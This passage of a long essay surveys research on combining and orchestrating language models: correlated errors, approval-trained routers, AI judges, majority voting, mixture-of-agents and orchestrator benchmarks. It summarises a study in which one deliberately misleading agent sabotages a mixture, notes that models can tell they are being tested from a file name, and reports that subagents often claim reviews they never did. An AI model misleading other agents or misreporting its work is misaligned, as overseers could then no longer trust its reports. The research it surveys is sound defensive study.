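In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models' errors depart from independence. They gathered 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

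Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Goel and colleagues, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A buyer can't always tell which models are alike from the companies that made them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

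Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. But models also share errors on data with hardly any labelling mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.28 between models' yes-or-no answers on one such set of simple statements, where 0 would mean no connection.

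The pattern also shows up in specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If an official asked several of them a legal question and they all gave the same answer, it could easily be a shared error.

Shared errors distort the marks from AI judges too. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it chose the same one, and marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. A router that learns from such marks will underestimate how much better the best model is. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers.

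The obvious remedy is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 models with published weights from five families. They define false agreement as two models both accepting the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ · √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) · *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

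The formula shows why different origins may help less than hoped. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. False agreement is then 4% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but both models improve so that each accepts only 15% of false claims, false agreement falls to 6.8%.

The researchers compared model families by training small programs, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an official would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the two models have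 different makers.

### What contradictions can prove

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing any right answers, that models share some errors. They ask a model separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true. For the billing system, the claims might be that a page lets visitors change a payment without logging in, and that it doesn't. If a model labels both claims true, one of its answers is wrong, and the official can see this without reading any code. If two models do this, they share an error, because both have labeled the same false claim true.

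Suppose the official asks two models about 100 such pairs. On 10 pairs, both models accept the false claim, and on 6 of those they also accept the true one. The official can count these 6 contradictions. On the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the official cannot distinguish from both models being right.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. The rest were too consistent to detect this way. On three of the four datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and contradictions alone could prove that between 2% and 11% was false. On the fourth, which contained simple statements, less than 3% was false. The models answered immediately, without written reasoning, so current systems that reason at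 length may do better.

The researchers also proved that, without an assumption about which claims are true, no further analysis of the same answers can raise the lower limit or rule out that everything the models agree on is false. The official can therefore show without an answer key that two models are unreliable, but not that they are reliable. Contradictions are still worth counting, because a model that often contradicts itself about the payment pages shouldn't be reviewing them.

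Reading the models' internal activity can reveal more, but it requires examples already marked right or wrong. A program trained on such examples to find shared errors was given random pairs of answers the models had agreed on, one wrong and one right. It rated the wrong answer as more likely to be an error 82% of the time. This fell to about 65% on kinds of data it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

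### Learning from approval

A more common substitute for known answers is user approval. Developers trained RouteLLM on votes for the better of two answers, and a delegation system can build a model's reputation from its clients' judgments. Approval is easy to collect in large amounts, and for a holiday itinerary or a polite letter it may be close to what matters.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why approval is a poor guide to some other work. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people misjudge the results in systematic ways. Their main example is deciding, from a mass of experiments, whether a new AI system is safe. They argue that this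 work could go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone.

Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may also be unfamiliar. In one of the paper's examples, an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. AI systems can also produce arguments that people can't follow, and so many of them that reviewers are pressed to hurry.

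Combining the evidence is a separate problem, because ten sound papers may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper is certain to give a reassuring result if the system is safe and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results leave about a 0.1% chance that the system is dangerous. But if there is a 5% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would make all ten reassuring either way, the chance that the system is dangerous is almost 5%, about fifty times as high, even if every calculation in the papers is correct.

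Human research has these problems too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that turned out not to exist. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science usually recovers because later experiments expose the mistake, whereas releasing a dangerous AI system might leave no chance to correct the error. Their claim that errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research is plausible, but they support it with an argument about incentives and training and don't measure the difference.

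A router that learns from approval creates the same pressure by choosing among models, even if nobody retrains them. Suppose the official approves every report in which they see no flaw:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that the official can see | 8% | 1% |
| Flaw that the official can't see | 4% | 15% |
| Good reports | 88% | 84% |
| Approved reports | 92% | 99% |
| Approved reports that contain a flaw | 4.3% | 15.2% |

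Model A writes more good reports, but the router will learn to use model B. Collecting more approvals will only reinforce the wrong choice. The official will see fewer bad reports and may conclude that the router is working well. Model makers who want the router to choose their models also have a reason to fix the visible flaws first.

The harm depends on how closely approval matches quality. If every flaw were visible, model A would win with 88% approval against 84%. Approval from a competent reviewer is therefore much better training data than approval from the official, though any flaws the reviewer missed would cause the same harm on a smaller scale.

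### How well AI judges do on work without clear criteria

If the official's approval is uninformative, an AI judge's assessment might be more useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no answer key. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

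The researchers found it difficult to judge between proposals. Before the discussions, their preferences matched their colleagues' an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion helped, partly because some people had misread a proposal. Among the revised preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated 77% human agreement.

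The models had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored near 50%, although both were among the strongest models of the time at general work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

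One reader on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time and better tools might raise both scores. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so part of its difficulty may be in comparing answers to the same question.

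The researchers' preferences are not ground truth either. A model that disagreed with them may occasionally have been right, and if the whole field has a blind spot, a model would have to share it to get a perfect score. TASTE therefore measures whether a model can stand in for an expert. On this evidence, models can't yet do so for research proposals, and a router that used one as its judge would learn very little.

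In the earlier calculation, a pass from the competent reviewer raised the chance that a security report was good from 90% to 98%. A pass from a weak judge that approved 60% of good reports and 40% of bad ones would raise it to only 93%.

### Finding answers that don't depend on the judge

The most direct remedy is to use hidden test cases, where somebody knows the answer but neither the model nor the reviewer under test does. One source is an old version of the billing code, with weaknesses that programmers found later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two others for research on supervision: tasks that experts can judge but ordinary reviewers can't, and finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends.

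The number of cases needed depends on the stakes. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than 9.1% of the time, a tester needs 32 independent cases without a failure, because 0.909³² is just under 0.05. If a wrong report did a hundred times as much harm as a right one did good, the tester would need about 300 cases. A model that errs only 5% of the time would have about a 19% chance of passing the 32-case test, so a fair test would have to allow some failures and include more cases. A single city would struggle to assemble that many cases, though many cities together might be able to.

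A small set of expert answers can also show which outputs most need checking. In *When to Trust the Map*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 match reports of security weaknesses in cars to a standard list of attack methods. They ran the model five times on each step to measure its consistency, and used a separate language model call to check each match against the report. They then used 62 expert-labelled reports to turn these signals into a probability that the match was right. The system accepts matches above a high threshold, sends doubtful ones to an analyst, and holds back the least likely.

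In the strictest setting, 87.8% of the automatically accepted matches were right, more than double the share among all the candidates. That would save an analyst a lot of work, but about 12% of the accepted matches were wrong, which would be too many for the official, whose limit is 9.1%. The method worked because experts had labelled reports of the same kind, and the city would need its own labels for billing systems.

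Errors are sometimes discovered later. If a thief exploits a weakness that the security model missed, the city learns that the report was wrong. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it is incomplete. Suppose the model misses a serious weakness in 20% of reviews, and 30% of those weaknesses come to light within a year. The record will show failures in only 6% of reviews, which looks safely below 9.1%. Delayed outcomes are better for comparing models. If a rival missed a weakness in 10% of reviews and the same share were discovered, its recorded rate would be 3%, still half the first model's. But the comparison is misleading if one model's mistakes are harder for thieves and programmers to find.

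*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies this approach to research. Six language models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods to the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. A match with later papers may reflect fashion as much as merit, but a separate blind review by experts had similar results. The reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind in their chances of success, and they gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

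Both kinds of evidence can also show whether models with different origins fail differently. On 200 hidden cases, the security and general models should share about 4 mistakes if their errors are independent, and about 16 if their errors overlap as in the earlier example. The official can read that count without understanding any of the cases.

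## Can combining several models replace checking?

An official who can't tell which of three models to trust could use all three and take the majority answer. A mistake by one model would then do no harm as long as the other two were right. If this worked well enough, nobody would need to choose a model or check its answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea dates back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a jury voting on a yes-or-no question will reach the right answer. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of his jury theorem, including that jurors are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. If the assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

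If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and with five such models this rises to 94.2%. But if the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many models there are.

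The city's models differ in accuracy (90%, 80% and 70% in the earlier example). If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the security model alone. If the security and general models share 8 mistakes per 100 questions, the majority's accuracy falls to 87.8%, and the official would do better to use the security model for everything. But the official would have to know which model is best. The vote is still clearly better than picking one of the three at random, which would give an average accuracy of 80%.

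In practice, voting among models has sometimes beaten the best single model and sometimes done worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote offers no way to identify which one. Voting worked better in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. A vote of three classifiers was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them. All three used the same underlying model but received different inputs, and neither of the other two made between 24% and 30% of each one's mistakes.

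Adding more models helps little when some questions mislead most of them. Suppose each model is right on 90% of ordinary questions but on only 20% of the trickiest tenth. One model scores 83%, a majority vote of three scores 88.5%, and a majority vote of a thousand would score 90%, because it would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every tricky one wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar floor on the error rate for large committees whose members share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges with shared errors provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

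### Mistakes that every model makes

Voting can't help on questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β. An oracle router, which always picks a model with the right answer if there is one, would be right on the remaining 1 − β, and no cascade or vote that returns one of the models' own answers can do better. In one set of mathematics problems, 5.2% had no correct answer from any of the 67 models in the study, so the limit was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

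Counting how often each pair of models errs together isn't enough to find β. Suppose four kinds of question are equally common, and two pools of three models get these wrong:

| Kind of question | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both pools, each model is wrong half the time and each pair errs together a quarter of the time. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first pool and on none in the second. A majority vote would be right 75% of the time in the first pool and 25% in the second. A city with hidden test cases should therefore count how often all the models fail together and how often a majority fails, as well as how often each pair does. In Chen's mathematics test, a standard estimate from pairs put β at 2.1%, less than half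 its actual value, though there were only 17 problems that every model failed.

The question format also mattered. When models chose from listed options, at least one was right on each of 79 advanced science questions, but every model failed the same 10 when they had to write their own answers. A security review has no list of options, so results from multiple-choice tests may make combining models look safer than it would be for the city.

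### How a mixture of agents works

A program can count votes on a yes-or-no question, but it can't combine security reviews that way because each is several pages of prose. A mixture of agents can combine written reports using several layers of models. In the first layer, each model, called a proposer, writes a report alone. Each model in the second layer receives the request and all the first-layer reports, then writes a new report. Further layers can repeat this step before the aggregator writes the version that the official sees.

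In the original experiments, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* used six open models in three layers. The prompt told later models to "critically evaluate" the answers they received, because some might be biased or wrong. The mixture scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The score is how often a language model judge prefers a system's answers to those of an older GPT-4 on 805 everyday instructions, adjusted for length. It therefore measures the judge's preference, which may differ from correctness.

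Rewriting did much better than having a model pick one of the proposed answers. This makes sense for a security review. If one report lists a hole in the login page and another lists one in the payment page, the aggregator can include both. Chen's limit doesn't apply here, since the final answer doesn't have to match any proposal. But the aggregator can also add mistakes that no proposer made.

### Different models or the best one repeated

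A mixture can also combine several answers from the same model, since these usually differ somewhat. The 2024 paper found that a two-layer mixture scored 61.3% with six different models and 56.7% with six answers from one model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. WizardLM was a better choice of proposer, with a score of 63.8%.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared combining answers from several models with combining several answers from the best one. Six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models tested, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when combined, while the mixture of all six models scored 59.1%. Adding a weaker model makes the answers more varied but lowers their overall quality. Across about 70 mixtures on each of three other tests, quality and variety both improved results, but quality mattered more.

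The researchers also built a test that should have favoured mixing models. It combined general knowledge, code and mathematics, and each of three models was best at one of them. The best mixture beat repeated answers from the best all-round model by only 0.35 points. Repeated answers from the specialist in each subject beat the mixture by 2.7 points. Someone who knows the kind of task may therefore gain more by routing it to a specialist than by mixing models.

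Later tests mostly agree. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. But when the models were about equally good, combining different ones beat repeating the best one by an average of 2.7 points. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three difficult science benchmarks and found that larger pools nearly always did worse than their best member, even when an AI judge chose among the answers. Mixtures drawn from one family of models did best. On one benchmark, voting among five answers from the best single model raised its score to 32.2%, from 29.4% with one answer.

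Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. In their experiments, two different agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. The experiments used small models, and one of the main comparisons was between a mixture and the average of its members rather than the best of them. That comparison may explain much of the conflict, because a mixture can easily beat the average and still lose to the best model. To decide whether to mix models, the official would need to know how good each one is, which again requires graded reviews.

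### What one misleading agent can do

A mixture also lets every participant influence the result. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested what happens when one participant deliberately misleads the others. They used three proposers, three agents that rewrote the proposals, and one aggregator.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a mixture of models with no misleading agents scored 49.2%, while its aggregator alone scored 38.1%. One misleading agent in the second layer reduced the mixture's score to 37.9%, which cancelled the whole gain.

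The other test, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other agents, much as the official relies on people and programs that can read code. In the worst case, where each agent saw only part of the passage, one misleading agent cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no help. The researchers had told the honest agents the right answers, so an ordinary mixture would probably start well below 92.8%.

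A stronger aggregator helped on QuALITY. The next figures come from a version in which all the other agents saw the whole passage. They also show the effect of an agent that received a wrong answer and argued for it without knowing it was wrong.

| Aggregator | All agents right | One honestly mistaken | One deliberately misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (smallest) | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
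| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (largest) | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

Ordinary mistakes by one agent therefore did little harm when the aggregator was strong and the other agents were right. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, a misleading agent reduced the performance of larger aggregators about as much as that of smaller ones.

The best defences sorted answers into two groups by their embeddings and discarded the smaller group. One raised accuracy on QuALITY from 44% to 82%, and two recovered all of the lost score on AlpacaEval 2.0. A defence that labelled each answer's group for the aggregator but discarded none reached only 55% on QuALITY. These defences rely on misleading answers being in the minority. If only the security model found the serious hole in the billing system, the same filter could discard its report.

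### What the merged answer hides

The aggregator is itself judging outputs, because it keeps some findings and drops others. With the same six proposers, the 2024 mixture scored from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model was the aggregator. It scored only 52.9% with WizardLM, the best proposer, as aggregator, so a model's good record at writing answers doesn't show that it can judge them. An aggregator that reads three security reports also hasn't verified them unless it examines the code or tries the attacks.

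The aggregator also decides, usually without saying so, how many reports must contain a finding before the official hears of it. Suppose three models each miss 20% of real weaknesses and raise a false alarm on 10% of safe pages, all independently:

| Findings that reach the official | Weaknesses missed | Safe pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any that one model reports | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Those that at least two report | 10.4% | 2.8% |
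| Only those that all three report | 48.8% | 0.1% |

An official who worries most about missed holes should want the first rule, if a programmer can handle the false alarms. A merged report doesn't show which rule the aggregator used, or whether it used one.

The number of votes on each side is also useful evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A two-vote lead gives odds of (0.7 / 0.3)² to 1 that the majority is right, and a four-vote lead raises the probability from 84.5% to 96.7%. Under the official's limit of 9.1% errors, the overall accuracy would justify acting on the answer, but an eight-to-six vote would not. Someone who sees only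 the merged answer can't tell how close the vote was.

Keeping the minority's reasoning can also help recover right answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where most agents were wrong and a minority was right, which a majority vote always gets wrong. The researchers warn that a judging model may also favour the larger group. Their system finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge and has a specially trained model compare the evidence there. It beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average, and on a school mathematics test it correctly answered 65% of the cases that a vote would have got wrong. An ordinary AI judge did no better than voting overall. The agents were small models, and the questions had known answers, which the researchers also needed to train the judge.

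### Disagreement as an alarm

Some tools show where the models disagree. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* (2026) describes one that has three models from different companies review the same code separately. The program sorts their findings by how many models reported them and leaves the decision to the programmer. When the tool reviewed its own code, all three models reported three problems of medium severity, but only two reported a more severe one, a risk of loading malicious software. The tool's developer says that a finding from a single model sometimes turns out to be the most valuable, though this is an impression from using the tool rather than a measurement.

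In an optional debate mode, the models see one another's anonymized comments and often change their positions. Agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because the models have influenced one another. A system that uses disagreement as a warning sign should therefore keep the models' answers from before the debate.

The official can't settle a dispute about payment code but can see that there is one, and can send that page to a consultant. This works best with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about every page. In a free-form report, silence about a page could mean that the model found it safe or never looked. For the city's three models, 100 such questions would come out as follows:

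| | Independent errors | Security and general models share errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree and are right | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| The models disagree | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Error rate when all three agree | 1.2% | 4.2% |

In either case, the official could act on unanimous answers and pay for expert help with fewer than half of the questions. But when models make the same errors, they disagree less often, and more of their mistakes occur without any disagreement to flag them. An official who saw only the number of disagreements would therefore mistake the more dangerous set of models for the better one.

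Using only small models, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a less computationally demanding way to flag wrong answers. The less likely a second model rates the wording of the first model's answer, the more strongly the method flags that answer. On a general-knowledge test, it flagged a random wrong answer more strongly than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a method based on the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The second model had to be different from the first on that test, but not more capable. On a trivia test, the figure was only 42% for one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, and Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge.

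Disagreement can also show what to ask the expert. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) studied the labelling of large collections of text. A program turned disputed cases into questions for experts, whose written answers guided changes to the labelling rules. The city could ask its consultant why two models rated a payment page safe and one didn't, which is a smaller job than reviewing the whole system.

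The consultant should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because mistakes that all the models share remain there. In the example with shared errors, checking ten of these answers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake, so finding none would be weak evidence that there are none.

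## Can the choosing be left to an AI?

The official could give the whole security review to an orchestrator instead of choosing among models or arranging votes between them. The orchestrator would split the review among subagents. Routers that see only the request rarely do much better than the best single model, but an orchestrator can also write instructions for each subagent, read the results and assign more work.

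### How an orchestrator learns

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator built at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Conductor is a small language model that directs much larger ones. For each problem, it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary English, the ID number of the worker model that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that worker may see. The last step's output is the final answer. For the billing system, a plan might have one model list the pages that handle card data, a second look for weaknesses in them, and a third try to refute the second's findings.

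The Conductor learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn high rewards. A plan earned 0 if a program couldn't read it, 0.5 if the program could read it but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the final answer matched the known solution. The Conductor wrote a group of plans for each problem, and the system carried out all the readable ones. The training then compared each plan's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

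*A* = (*r* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

A positive *A* makes similar plans more likely, and a negative *A* makes them less likely. If two of four plans give the right answer and two give a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so *A* is +1 for the successful plans and −1 for the others.

The training used only 960 problems from mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The workers included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models. The table compares the Conductor with the best single worker on each test, using the highest scores the researchers could find or reproduce.

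| Test | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 37.5% | 37.9% |

Across all seven tests, the Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5 averaged 74.8%. Choosing the best worker for each test in hindsight would have averaged 75.8%, so about 1.5 points of the gain came from more than matching a model to a type of test. The lead was much larger when the researchers ran every model under the same restricted settings. Under those settings, the Conductor averaged 61.9% on three tests not used in training, and the best single worker averaged 52.3%.

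Better instructions seem to explain part of this. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller Conductor, which came to use the same three strong workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger Conductor still scored higher, which the researchers attribute to its better-written subtasks. An official who controlled only the choice of workers would therefore have no say over how the subtasks are written, which affects the result considerably.

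The Conductor also learned to have workers verify and refine one another's answers, although it wasn't specifically rewarded for verification. It used more steps on difficult programming problems than on factual questions. One version could read the result of its first plan and write another. When GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on BigCodeBench, this version gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini, which raised the score from 37.8% to 40%. That improvement came from looking at outputs, which a router that chooses in advance can't do.

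### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on whether the plan is readable and whether the final answer is right. A plan that reaches the right answer earns 1 even if it relies on a false intermediate step or its verifying worker approves everything. This may not matter much on problems with reliable answer keys, because careless plans should fail more often over many problems.

The billing system has no answer key. If every readable plan earned 0.5 because nobody could confirm the answer, each reward would equal the average and the orchestrator would learn nothing from training. Developers would need another source of rewards. They could use an AI judge, but the orchestrator might then learn to produce reports that the judge rates highly. It would be better to plant flaws in copies of real systems and reward the orchestrator for finding them, though it might learn to look mainly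 for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant.

Developers could also train an orchestrator on checkable problems and hope that its skill carries over. The Conductor offers some evidence for this, since it did well on kinds of test it hadn't trained on, but all of those tests had known answers too. Planning how to answer a science question may have a lot in common with planning a security review, but only the review requires someone to decide when the search for weaknesses is complete.

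### How well current models orchestrate

Most orchestrators are general language models that developers have instructed to manage others. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on 400 tasks of eight kinds. Each orchestrator could not use tools or answer a task itself, and the researchers hid part of the material from it. It had to create subagents, choose a model for each from a pool of mostly cheaper ones, and combine their results.

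The orchestrators' average scores ranged from 25.2 to 50.5 out of 100, with GPT-5.4 first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second at 43.5. The task most like the official's was to find the cause of a software failure from records of what the system had done. GPT-5.4 scored highest on it, with only 10, and five of the ten orchestrators scored 4 or less. Developers have since released stronger models than any tested, so the best orchestrators would probably score much higher now.

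Delegating the work didn't always help. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 working alone, but on a task that involved downloading files it scored higher alone, 40.1 against 34.3. Gao and colleagues ran only the cheaper models alone, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have done better without subagents.

A language model also scored how well each orchestrator split up the work, assigned it and merged the results. Merging was the weakest of these skills, which is a problem for the official, who sees only the merged report. Facts can change meaning at this stage as well as disappear. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, one agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes another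 blackout.

Spending more didn't reliably improve the results. Weaker orchestrators often made more calls and repeated work without getting better answers, so a high cost doesn't mean the review was thorough.

The software company Writer found similarly large differences between models. In *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), its staff tested six models in the company's own orchestration software, which lets a model create subagents and merge their results. The completion rates on delegation tasks were:

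| Model | Delegation tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70% |
| GLM 5.1 | 58% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 42% |

Writer sells the software and makes Palmyra X6, the model with the top score. The study had only 22 tasks, few of which can have been about delegation, and language models judged the results. The one-point lead is therefore meaningless, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. An orchestration feature that is useful with one model can be unreliable with another.

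In Writer's design, each subagent returns a short summary, and the software stores its citations in a separate file that the orchestrating model doesn't read. This saves money and keeps long documents out of the orchestrator's context. But the orchestrator normally trusts the summary without checking it, and agents often report complete reviews that they didn't carry out.

### How models choose whom to rely on

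An orchestrator that can't check a subagent's work might still know which subagents have been reliable. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models can use other models' track records. They gave a model a question, other models' answers to it, and those models' answers to five earlier questions.

Small models that received everything at once mostly ignored their peers' track records. In the experiment, a model trained with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, and the peers switched roles for the final question. A model that relied on track records would have followed the peer that was now wrong and done much worse. On one mathematics test, accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so the model was mainly judging the answers in front of it. When both peers were wrong, however, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

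The remedy was to separate the two jobs. The model first read only the record and described how reliable each peer was. It then saw the new question and answers along with its description. This way, large models named the most reliable peer more than 85% of the time. In a test where three of the four peers gave deliberately altered answers, Gemini 3 Pro answered all 40 science questions correctly in one version, compared with 90% on its own.

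The task was easier than an orchestrator's usual one, because there was always one strong peer and the rest were much weaker or deliberately wrong. The record, as Zhou and colleagues define it, also doesn't show which past answers were right, so a model has to work that out. An orchestrator that can't recognise a good security review would have the same difficulty with past reviews. Relying on the record is also risky. When the trusted peer gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A subagent that has been reliable for a year could cause the same problem if an update made it less reliable.

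Orchestrators may also have to choose between a program and a person, such as the security model and a human consultant. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms on 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the humans higher, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

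The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. The algorithm was the better predictor half the time, so a good judge would have bet on it half the time. On predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of cases. Most of them favoured algorithms in their bets, although they had favoured humans in their earlier ratings.

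Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and any remaining preference for algorithms was too small to be sure of. The average trust ratings were now nearly equal, but when they differed, the algorithm more often got the higher one, a slight reversal of the old mismatch. Anyone choosing an orchestrator should therefore test its choices rather than ask what it trusts, because its answer may be misleading and may change from one generation to the next.

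Other cues can interfere as well. *TrustFork* (September 2026) found that the identity an agent displays can outweigh evidence that contradicts it.

### Why a clean record alone may not be enough

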